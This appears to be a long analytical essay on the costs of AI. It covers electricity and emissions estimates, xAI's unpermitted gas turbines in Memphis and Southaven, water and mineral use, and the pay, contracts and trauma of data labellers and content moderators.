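Ten short answers a day use 3.4 Wh per person, so a billion people would draw about 0.14 GW. One agent job a day uses 150 Wh per person, or 6.25 GW for a billion people, with a range of 2.5 to 12 GW based on the table. Over a year, the agent jobs would use about 55 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) at 6.25 GW, and the short answers little more than 1 TWh. The agent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, since a billion people don't give coding jobs to agents every day.

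Someone who only chats with AI uses little electricity doing so. Rottenberg and colleagues put Belgium's average consumption at about 19,000 Wh per person per day, and ten short answers use less than a five-thousandth of that. They still think that, for a popular model, inference (answering requests) soon uses more electricity than training. At 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day and 0.3 Wh each, ten days of answers would use more electricity than one outside estimate gives for all the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

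Multiplying the median energy per request by the number of requests can underestimate total use, though, because a few requests may use far more than the median. Suppose nine requests use 0.3 Wh each and one uses 5 Wh. Multiplying the median of 0.3 Wh by ten gives 3 Wh, but the total is 7.7 Wh.

Garland and Heneghan simulated this problem for Australian universities. In their model, the median request takes 0.297 Wh and the mean 0.797 Wh, and the most demanding tenth of requests uses about 58% of the energy. They also count the calls that software makes to a model out of the user's sight. A university that multiplied the median by the number of messages its users typed would underestimate the electricity its AI use consumes by a factor of about 3.4 today, and by a factor of about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents.

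These factors depend on an assumed mix of tasks, which Garland and Heneghan call illustrative. A university where people mostly ask short questions would see a smaller gap. The model's median is close to the figures from Google and OpenAI, but this is weaker support than it seems because several of the model's assumptions come from a Microsoft study that is itself one of the published estimates. The point about medians and means holds regardless. Google's 0.24 Wh is a median, so nobody can calculate Gemini's total consumption from it.

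The totals are modest for now. A university with 20,000 students would use about 17 megawatt-hours a year for AI, with a plausible range of 3 to 47. That is roughly two to three times Belgium's annual electricity use per person. In the 2030 scenario, the university would use 287 megawatt-hours a year.

### What the world's data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates the electricity use of whole data centres, avoiding the problem of adding up individual requests. In April 2026 it put this use at 485 TWh for 2025 and projected about 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. These figures cover everything data centres do, including video streaming, email and banking, and AI's share is hard to determine.

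Most of the growth in data centres' electricity use seems to come from AI. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those that specialise in AI used 50% more, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Kauf (2026), of the IEA, projects in *Powering the Digital Economy* that consumption will triple at AI sites by 2030 and grow by 40% at conventional data centres. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make a much faster rise unlikely before 2030, but the agency thinks demand could exceed its projection afterwards.

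The emissions are a small share of the world's total. In 2025 the IEA's *AI and climate change* put them at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, excluding backup generators, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The 2026 report projects that they will nearly double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

Some people argue that there is no reason to single out AI, because electricity does the same damage whether it powers a chatbot or a microwave. They think governments should clean up the grid and let people use the power as they like. Luccioni and colleagues reply that AI already does environmental harm that its price doesn't include, and that a society with a limited carbon budget may reasonably prefer some uses to others. Their first point supports taxing all carbon as much as it supports rules on AI.

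AI's rapid growth is the better reason to pay attention to it. The IEA expects emissions to rise up to 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation, and companies are building new fossil-fuel plants to supply data centres. The agency thinks data-centre sites could have between 15 and 27 GW of gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. A 2% share is also not enough by itself to justify dismissing AI's emissions, since almost any industry's emissions look small against a large enough total.

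### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Developers can fairly point out that the energy needed for a given task is falling at a remarkable rate. Google's 33-fold drop took one year, and the IEA puts the fall across AI tasks at tenfold a year or more. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, it calculates, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. In 2022 David Patterson and colleagues argued that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. (This was the paper that Meta linked as its method for Llama 3.1.)

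Past experience also supports the optimists. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters in the early 2000s predicted a huge rise in electricity use from the internet, which never came, partly because data centres became much more efficient. Rottenberg and colleagues report that between 2015 and 2022 the work done by data centres grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20 to 70%.

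Luccioni and colleagues, however, point to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency can lead to greater total use. Heilinger and colleagues also warned about this effect. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines improved. As evidence that AI follows this pattern, Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation of chips does more work per unit of energy. The effect can also spread to other products. For example, when phone makers add AI features that only run on new models, people replace phones that still work.

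This evidence shows that efficiency hasn't reduced total electricity use so far, but not that it caused the increase. If the energy per task falls to a tenth, total use rises only when people run more than ten times as many tasks, or much heavier ones. According to the IEA, active users at the major providers roughly tripled in a year. If everyone had kept doing the same things, electricity use at AI sites should have dropped sharply, but it rose by half. Heavier tasks, more tasks per person and more training must account for the difference.

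Some of that is surely rebound, since few people would run an agent for hours if each step cost what it did in 2023. But models can also now do jobs they couldn't do before at any price, and the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 in expectation of future demand. Luccioni and colleagues don't estimate how much of the growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, and the data that companies publish are probably insufficient for such an estimate.

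Efficiency gains could still offset the growth in use. In Garland and Heneghan's 2030 scenario, the university's electricity use would stay at today's level if each task took about a seventeenth of the energy. According to the Microsoft study they cite, efficiency could improve 8 to 20 times by about then. An eightfold improvement would still leave the university using about twice as much electricity as now, while a twentyfold improvement would reduce its use slightly.

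### Energy that AI might save

AI could also reduce emissions elsewhere, perhaps by more than it causes. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, three to four times what it expects data centres to emit. Software can spot methane leaks in satellite images, for instance, or save around 10% of the energy that a large building uses for heating and cooling. The 2026 report puts the potential energy saving at 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use.

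Those estimates assume that companies and governments adopt the technology widely. The IEA found "currently no momentum" that would ensure this, and warned that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Many firms lack the necessary data, skills or digital equipment. AI developers shouldn't get credit now for possible future savings that depend on thousands of other companies changing how they work.

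AI already reduces some emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study using Google's data which found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. The evidence for larger savings is weaker. Rottenberg and colleagues point to two often-cited industry reports which claim that digital technology saves up to ten times the emissions it causes. Critics object that these reports extrapolate from small studies to whole economies.

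The kind of AI that produces the savings also matters. Most of the IEA's examples are specialised programs that control a machine, plan a route or search images for one thing. Bender and Muldowney's complaint about the word "AI" applies here, because a leak detector that would exist anyway can't justify a chatbot's emissions. A general-purpose model may also reduce emissions, for example by helping an engineer design a better battery, but its developer should then count only the savings from that battery, not those from everything called AI.

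A fair total also counts the ways AI could increase energy use and emissions. The IEA calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole 3% saving. Driverless cars could draw passengers away from trains and buses. Oil and gas companies were among the first to adopt AI, and they use it to find and extract more fuel. Luccioni and colleagues describe a Microsoft deal to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the resulting emissions could far exceed the carbon the company aimed to remove that year. Microsoft left those emissions out of its carbon accounts.

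## Local damage from data centres, chip plants and mines

It makes sense to measure carbon dioxide emissions as a share of the world total, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere and does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Most other harms stay near their source. Exhaust is most concentrated over the nearest streets, and a shrinking aquifer affects the towns above it.

The gas plant that Elon Musk's company xAI is building in Southaven, Mississippi, could do both global and local harm. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports, from xAI's own permit application, that the plant's yearly emissions could exceed 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of pollutants that are harmful to breathe. The greenhouse gases would be under 0.02% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The people most exposed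 to the air pollutants live in and around one city, and clean air elsewhere would not reduce their exposure.

### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, explains that the grid couldn't deliver enough power on the company's timetable, so it brought in portable gas turbines. More than 30 of them helped to run its first Memphis site, Colossus. The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines there in July 2025. Two campaign groups appealed, and in December the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper.

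The second site, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that at least 27 were there by April 2026. By July the regulator had counted 69, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. Together they could generate about 1,775 megawatts (MW), as much as some of the state's largest power plants.

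Gaffney visited Taylor Logsdon, who bought a $79,000 house nearby about 11 years ago. The turbines sound like a plane that never leaves, and her children say the noise keeps them awake. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but it does little to muffle the noise. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. On the Tennessee side, about 94% of the people living within five miles of the plant are Black (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

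The NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which requires major polluters to get a permit before they build. In Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, its lawyers say the 27 turbines at xAI's data-centre power plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 500 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are potential emissions, not measurements of what people breathed. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

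xAI's main defence is that it relied on what the regulator had told it. It also argued that the constitution doesn't allow citizens' groups to bring such cases. The federal government took its side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed the request in July, as reported by Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, although Earthjustice says the EPA had itself ruled that turbines like these need permits.

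Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that this view didn't bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. These rulings concerned whether the case could go ahead, and the court has yet to decide on penalties. The regulator responded that it isn't a party to the case and that the order doesn't bind it (Rozier, 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*).

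In March a state board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1,200 MW, and it upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 as the permanent ones start up (Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

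Two smaller disputes are also open. xAI told investors it could be fined up to $6.1 million for starting construction without the permits meant to keep runoff out of streams. Rozier reports that the work affected about 30 acres and that the company says it is cooperating. Residents have proposed a class action over the power plant's noise. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of its claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

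xAI's reliance on the regulator reduces its blame for lacking a permit, but the exemption didn't stop it from fitting better controls. The 27 turbines in the complaint could emit about 4.8 tons of pollutants a year for each megawatt of capacity, while the permanent plant's application works out at about 1.1. The two figures may not cover exactly the same pollutants, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that xAI could have avoided much of the pollution by waiting for cleaner equipment. The national-security argument has a similar weakness. It is a reason to supply Colossus 2 with power, but the government would also need to show that the country couldn't wait for controls.

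The permanent plant will also do harm. The NAACP cites an independent study that puts the health damage from its particle pollution at $30 million to $44 million a year. Gaffney quotes an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can earn at least $10 million a year per megawatt. According to the IEA, on-site gas plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the computers demand, so a 1,200 MW plant might support about 700 MW of computing and bring in $7 billion a year. The health damage would be well under 1% of that. Not all of that revenue is profit, but xAI could probably afford to compensate the people it harms or to filter the exhaust more thoroughly. Rozier notes that in October it offered to buy homes near the site. That helps neighbours who want to leave, but not those who want to stay or people further away who breathe the same particles.

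### How data centres affect other people's electricity bills

The usual alternative to on-site turbines is to connect to the grid, which can pass some of the cost to other customers. Data centres are concentrated in a few places. Tubaro reports that they use around 20% of metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia.

A large data centre may need a new substation and power lines, and a utility can usually recover the cost from all its customers. If the data centre then uses less power than its owner asked for, or never opens, the other customers keep paying for equipment they didn't need.

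The rest comes from generation. Many grid operators pay power stations to be available at times of peak demand. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, sets this "capacity" price by auction, and every successful station in an area generally gets the same price. Suppose a grid needs 100,000 MW at its peak and capacity costs $100 per megawatt per day, or $10 million a day. New data centres add 5,000 MW, and the shortage pushes the price up to $200, which raises the total to $21 million a day. The data centres pay $1 million of that, their full share at the new price. Everyone else pays $20 million, twice as much as before for the same electricity.

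The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can also lower electricity prices where a grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the grid needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9 cents.

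So prices need not rise, but the IEA does not expect that outcome to be automatic. Data centres are built faster than power stations and transmission lines. Their developers often request larger connections than they need at first, and the sites fill with servers over several years, so planners can't be sure how much to build. Prices are likely to rise where the grid is already short of power. Governments and regulators decide who pays. They can charge data centre operators for the upgrades their sites require, or connect them sooner if they agree to cut their use when supplies are tight.

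At the White House in March 2026, technology companies promised to pay for the electricity their data centres use, including by generating it themselves. xAI committed to 1.2 gigawatts, the capacity of its Southaven plant (E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The promise may protect households in Memphis from higher bills, but it doesn't compensate neighbours for noise and dirty air, and a company that generates its own power with gas may make both worse.

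### Water

Figures for water use can refer to either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, lake, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part that doesn't return to its source, usually because it evaporates. A power station that passes river water through its pipes once may withdraw a very large amount and return nearly all of it, slightly warmer. One with a cooling tower withdraws much less but evaporates most of it.

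Data centres consume water directly, for cooling, and indirectly, through the power stations that supply them. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data centre that relied entirely on evaporation would consume about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour its computers used. If the computers drew 100 MW, it would consume about 3.5 million litres a day.

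The alternative to evaporative cooling is to circulate the same water through a sealed loop and cool it with outside air or refrigeration. This needs very little new water on site, but the fans and compressors generally use more electricity, especially in hot weather. Generating the extra electricity may cause emissions and, at some power stations, evaporates water. The sealed loop is probably better in a desert with plenty of solar power, while evaporation may do less harm beside a large lake on a coal-fired grid.

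The largest recent estimate comes from a June 2026 UN University study, summarised in Global Issues' *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* (2026). The study assigns a land footprint and a water footprint to each unit of electricity that data centres use, including the water needed to generate it. It concludes that by 2030 AI-related water consumption could equal the basic yearly domestic needs of 1.3 billion people. The land footprint could exceed 14,500 square kilometres, about twice the size of the Jakarta metropolitan area.

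These totals depend heavily on what the study counts. Its projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 is close to the IEA's projection for data centres of every kind. If the water figure rests on that total, a good deal of the water attributed to AI is used by other computing. Common definitions of basic needs range from about 20 to 50 litres per person per day, which would put the water figure at between 10 and 25 litres per kilowatt-hour, many times what could evaporate at the data centre itself. Most of the water must therefore be used in electricity generation and supply chains. The figure may well include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, since, according to the study, some renewable sources lower carbon emissions but raise water use. It is a reasonable warning against looking only at carbon, but it can't show whether any particular town will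 run short of water.

Engineers often measure a data centre's water efficiency by dividing its water use by its electricity use, but this ratio doesn't show how much the site strains the local supply. Suppose a 1,000 MW site in a desert uses 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, while a 20 MW site beside a large lake uses 1.5. The desert site has a much better ratio, but it takes 4.8 million litres a day from a scarce supply, compared with 720,000 at the lakeside site. Research cited by Tubaro shows that operators do build in dry regions. A useful assessment compares a site's consumption in the driest months with the water available locally at that time.

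Sameer Shah makes a broader objection in *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* (Water Alternatives, 2026). In June the head of Microsoft said that a state-of-the-art data centre uses about as much water in a year as one restaurant. Shah replies that such comparisons can mislead people about the water used elsewhere in the supply chain, and that residents often object to much more than water use, including inequality and the way a data centre would change their town. He expects water-saving designs to do little to reduce opposition, and worries that companies will use them to justify building faster. He may be right about the politics, but a sealed cooling loop still leaves more water for other users where wells are running dry.

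### Chips from mine to dump

Much of the damage from hardware happens far from any data centre. For *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, Arnez-Jordan and colleagues held a two-day workshop in early 2025, where 18 experts from industry, universities and policy mapped the chip supply chain, ranked its risks and proposed remedies. Most of the experts worked in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and half came from industry. The workshop is good evidence of what European specialists worry about, but weaker evidence of conditions in mines and factories, for which the paper relies on earlier studies.

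Forced labour and child labour are common in tantalum, tin and tungsten mining, particularly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries. Miners often work without proper ventilation, and mine waste endangers people who live nearby.

Chip plants then print circuits onto thin slices of silicon called wafers. Finer circuits take more water, chemicals and materials, and the most advanced AI chips have some of the finest. Research from 2020 on semiconductor workplaces found that on average only 29% of the chemical ingredients had an exposure limit, and 33% of the chemical products contained at least one ingredient that the maker kept secret. Among the toxic substances, carcinogens were the most common, followed by chemicals that harm reproduction. Other research links such chemicals to leukaemia, several other cancers and miscarriage. Workers who fall ill may struggle to prove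 the cause if nobody will tell them which chemicals they handled.

These findings cover the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for cars, phones and washing machines. AI's share of mineral demand is even harder to establish. Tin goes mainly into solder for many kinds of electronics and tungsten mainly into hard cutting tools, so AI probably accounts for a small part of the demand for either. Tubaro describes a study of one generative AI service, which found that running it for a year required as much mineral and metal as making 5,659 smartphones. Web servers and users' own devices accounted for almost all of this, and the specialised chips that the debate usually concerns accounted for very little.

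An AI company that accounts for a small share of demand for a metal has limited influence when it refuses to buy, because the mine can sell to someone else. The company is still responsible for finding out where its metal comes from, especially when it can afford to pay more for a traceable supply.

Cleaner electricity can also increase mining. Tubaro cites IEA figures from 2021 showing that an offshore wind farm needs nine times as much mineral material as a gas plant of the same capacity. World demand for minerals could double by 2040 under existing policies and quadruple if countries cut emissions faster. Gas plants also need fuel for as long as they run, so these figures aren't a good argument for gas, but a developer that switches to wind power still has to consider the damage from mining. Once it counts its electricity as carbon-free, nearly all the emissions left in its accounts will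 come from making hardware and buildings.

Some of the workshop's experts added that governments are making the problem worse by competing to have their own chip plants, since each new plant needs water, energy and long-lasting chemicals. The concern is fair where plants duplicate each other, but a new plant under strict rules could also replace production at a dirtier one.

Chips and servers eventually become electronic waste. The UN University study projects up to 2.5 million tonnes of it a year from AI infrastructure by 2030, according to Global Issues. Tubaro notes that over three quarters of the world's electronic waste goes undocumented. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues report that some exporters disguise illegal dumping in poorer countries as charitable donations, and that mercury and cadmium from careless recycling can cause asthma and other illnesses.

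The workshop participants suggested labelling electronic devices with a coloured grade from A to E for the emissions from making them. Buyers would find that useful, but manufacturers can't grade a product accurately while their suppliers keep the necessary data secret. The label would also cover only emissions, so a chip could earn an A even if producing it had made workers ill.

### What residents gain and whether they can refuse

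Data centres can also benefit their neighbours. They bring construction work, some permanent jobs and often large property tax payments, which can pay for schools or keep other taxes down. xAI told the Mississippi permit board that approval would secure "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership" in the state, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The company also plans a $20 billion data centre in Southaven itself.

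Most construction jobs end when a data centre opens, and few people are needed to run it. Tax breaks can cancel much of the expected revenue. The benefits may also go to a different place from the damage. Any property tax on the Colossus 2 building goes to authorities in Tennessee, while the turbines that power it burn gas in Southaven, Mississippi. Southaven can tax the power plant, but meeting the fair-benefit test would also depend on what reaches the families who live beside it.

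Hundreds of residents denounced the plan for permanent turbines at a hearing in February 2026, and Floodlight found that no community member spoke in favour at the board's meeting in March. The seven-member board approved the plan unanimously. The NAACP complains that the board met on an election day, almost three hours away. It also argues that the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards, so state rules required xAI to secure matching emissions cuts from other polluters. The appeal went back to the same board, which upheld its decision.

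A hearing gives people a voice, but van Uffelen and colleagues also ask that those hit hardest have real influence, and residents here seem to have had little. They could speak, appeal and sue, but they had no vote on the outcome, and xAI didn't go through a permit process at all for the temporary turbines. Residents also lacked basic facts. The company has admitted to fewer than half of the 69 turbines, so nobody could sensibly agree or object to them all.

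A veto for every household would block almost everything, as the no-harm test did. A vote by the town or its elected council is more reasonable, provided the company first discloses the noise, emissions, water use and tax terms. Even then, a poor town may accept a bad offer because it has no other, and a council can approve a plant whose smoke drifts over the next town. Pollution limits are still necessary to protect people who had no vote. But a town with the power to refuse can at least ask for quieter turbines or a share of the revenue before construction starts, when changes are cheapest.

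## Pay and working conditions of data workers

Unlike the families beside the turbines in Southaven, data workers agree to their jobs, so a complaint on their behalf has to be about the terms of the work.

### The tasks and the companies in between

Some data workers label material for AI systems to learn from. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has done this work since 2018, describes one job in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). He zoomed in on the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs and outlined them. Other workers invent a question that a user might ask a chatbot, write the ideal answer and list what makes it ideal. Raters grade chatbots' conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Screeners sort violent or sexual material.

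Staff at outsourcing firms usually work at least partly in an office, while platform workers are mostly self-employed and pick up tasks at home. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) identified 116 outsourcing firms that do data work or content moderation. Of these, 94% do some or all of this work in the Global South, and nineteen advertise themselves as ethical or as providing work for disadvantaged people. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian firm that markets its data labelling as ethical, passes some of its work on to charities and small businesses in Western Asia and Africa.

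Platforms can form chains too. Workers can reach UHRS, Microsoft's system for small AI tasks, only through other companies, such as Clickworker. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), an Egyptian worker says Clickworker holds the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, which passes it to the worker's card at the start of the next month. Payment can therefore take more than two months.

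### How risk moves down the chain

Most platforms pay a fixed price per task. Suppose a task pays 10 cents and should take two minutes, which comes to $3 an hour. If the instructions are confusing and it takes five minutes, the worker earns $1.20 an hour. If she also spends an hour looking for tasks for every three hours of paid work, she earns 90 cents an hour. The client pays 10 cents a task in every case, so the worker bears the whole cost of bad instructions and slow periods. If the client rejects her work, she may get nothing.

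Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed 776 platform workers in 100 countries. About 31% had not been paid for some of their work, and 38% had been paid late.

Developers can end a project at short notice, and short contracts let outsourcing firms pass that risk on to workers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 81 data workers, nearly all of them content moderators. Of the 63 who gave the length of their contracts, 15 had contracts of under three months and 7 had no contract. Almost all the shortest contracts were at Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi. Twenty people had renewed three or more times, which suggests that the work often outlasted the contracts.

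Confidentiality clauses make it harder for data workers to object to their pay and conditions. Of the 63 people who listed problems with their work, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. A clause could protect developers' trade secrets by covering the content of a project, without stopping anyone from discussing wages or working conditions.

### What workers earn in Kenya and Egypt

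Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). They sent a ten-question form through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. The respondents volunteered and were not paid for taking part.

The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, with 42 respondents. Another 62 earned less and 30 earned more, but only one earned over $500. Kenya's national average is $540, according to the survey. Part of the gap comes from short hours, since nearly half the respondents worked under 40 hours a week. But about as many worked 40 to 60 hours, and someone who earns $250 a month for a 45-hour week makes about $1.30 an hour.

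Eighty-nine of the 134 workers said they saw graphic content at work, 60 of them every day. Wilson and colleagues found no clear link between this exposure and pay, even after accounting for hours and experience. The sample would probably have revealed a large bonus for distressing work, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

People who join a workers' collective are presumably more likely than others to have a grievance, and the study doesn't report how many people saw the form and ignored it. The survey therefore shows that dozens of people work on these terms, but it can't establish what a typical Kenyan data worker earns or what share see graphic material. The comparison of exposure with pay is more reliable than the totals because it is made within the same group.

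The answers I would trust least are from the 79 respondents who said they had worked directly for a large technology company, 51 of them for OpenAI. The instructions on the form were to leave out jobs through intermediaries, but Pidoux and colleagues found that workers sometimes name both the outsourcing firm and the company it served. Some of the 79 may likewise have named a company they worked for only through an outsourcing firm.

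Pidoux and colleagues also worked with the African Content Moderators Union to map the industry. They found 17 firms, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. They needed workers' help because firms change their names, and some describe data work as call-centre services. The map is more useful for the firms' locations than for their sizes, since it lists one firm as having more than three million employees, which seems implausible.

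In the survey that went with the map, 34 of the 58 people who answered the pay question earned between $251 and $500 a month. This pay is somewhat better than in the other Kenyan survey, but the two surveys are not fully independent. Both recruited respondents through organised workers, mostly in Kenya, and Mophat Okinyi, who used to label data at Sama, is an author of both. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work at the time. They could speak more freely than current staff, but may have had more reason to be angry.

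The Egyptian study covers people who work through platforms, and between 600 and 700 of them answered most of its questions. The average respondent earned about $59 a month, which Raymond and colleagues compare with a monthly minimum wage of $147. This comparison is misleading because the minimum wage is for a full-time job, and the average respondent spent only 12 hours a week on the platforms. The average respondent earned $1.22 an hour, more than the national average of $1.01 and the roughly 70 to 85 cents that a full-time worker on the minimum wage would earn.

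Earnings varied widely around this average. Nearly half of those who reported the previous month's earnings made less than $30, while about 4% made more than $300. If the top earners also had better hourly rates, the typical worker made less than $1.22 an hour. Incomes also rose and fell sharply from month to month, and three quarters of respondents needed the money to pay their bills.

### How the platforms score

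Fairwork also gave 16 platforms a score out of ten covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Among those that supply data work, Prolific scored 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2 and Clickworker 1, while Microworkers and Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 0. The three highest-rated platforms scored 8, but they mainly sell freelance services or translation.

A zero means the researchers found no reliable evidence that a platform met the standard. It doesn't prove that the platform treats workers badly. The scoring can also hide partial progress. Appen had evidence of a minimum-wage policy but got no point for it because it failed an earlier test on paying for all completed work. Even so, only 4 of the 16 platforms could show that most of their workers earned the local minimum wage.

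The ratings also cover whether workers can refuse tasks or complain, which is relevant to Vrousalis's account of exploitation. Six platforms met the contract standard that includes letting workers turn down tasks without damage to their standing. Of the data-work platforms above, only Prolific met it. Two fifths of the workers surveyed didn't know they could appeal against a decision. No platform bargained with a workers' organisation. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that people who complained together about a pay cut got banned.

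Platforms respond to Fairwork's ratings. They made 56 changes between July 2023 and the 2025 report, and the score of Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it rewrote its terms. Fairwork warns that someone still has to check whether the new rules help workers in practice.

### Specialists in richer countries

At the other end of the market, recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, an American start-up, hires professionals to write and grade material for AI developers. The company claims that it pays an average of $86 an hour and that 80% of its contractors live in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about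 $133 a day each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the average rate, so many contractors can't be earning a full-time income from it.

Less specialised American workers earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and most respondents were not paid for such time. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective wage to under $12 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

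Specialists share some of this insecurity. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and then joined Mercor. She had to install monitoring software, and managers never told her who the client was. She liked the work and the pay. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. The technology site AI Productivity reports that Mercor also ended a project with about 5,000 people and offered $16 an hour on its replacement, down from $21.

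Several disputes have reached the courts. American employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay, but independent contractors aren't. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are* (2025) notes that a class action accuses Surge AI, another data company, of deliberately classifying employees as contractors. The workers' lawyers argue that Surge demanded unpaid training, which a company wouldn't normally require of someone who runs their own business. In 2024, they made similar allegations against Scale AI, one of the largest data companies.

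When a project ends without notice, a Kenyan labeller is harmed more than a lawyer, because the lawyer can usually go back to practising law and the labeller may have no other work to return to.

### Trauma

The best evidence of psychological injury comes from social media moderation. Wilson and colleagues cite several studies that found high stress and symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators who view disturbing posts. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 63 people, nearly all of them content moderators, listed problems. Of these, 54 named high emotional stress and 47 named a lack of psychological support.

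Work on AI models can involve similar material. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, said in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) that he spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job sending sexual messages to strangers on behalf of supposed AI companions. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and his marriage suffered. In the United States, people suing Scale AI say they had to chat with a model about how to commit suicide or poison someone. Scale told AFP, in a story published by Dawn, that it warns workers about sensitive material, lets them stop at any time and offers an anonymous hotline.

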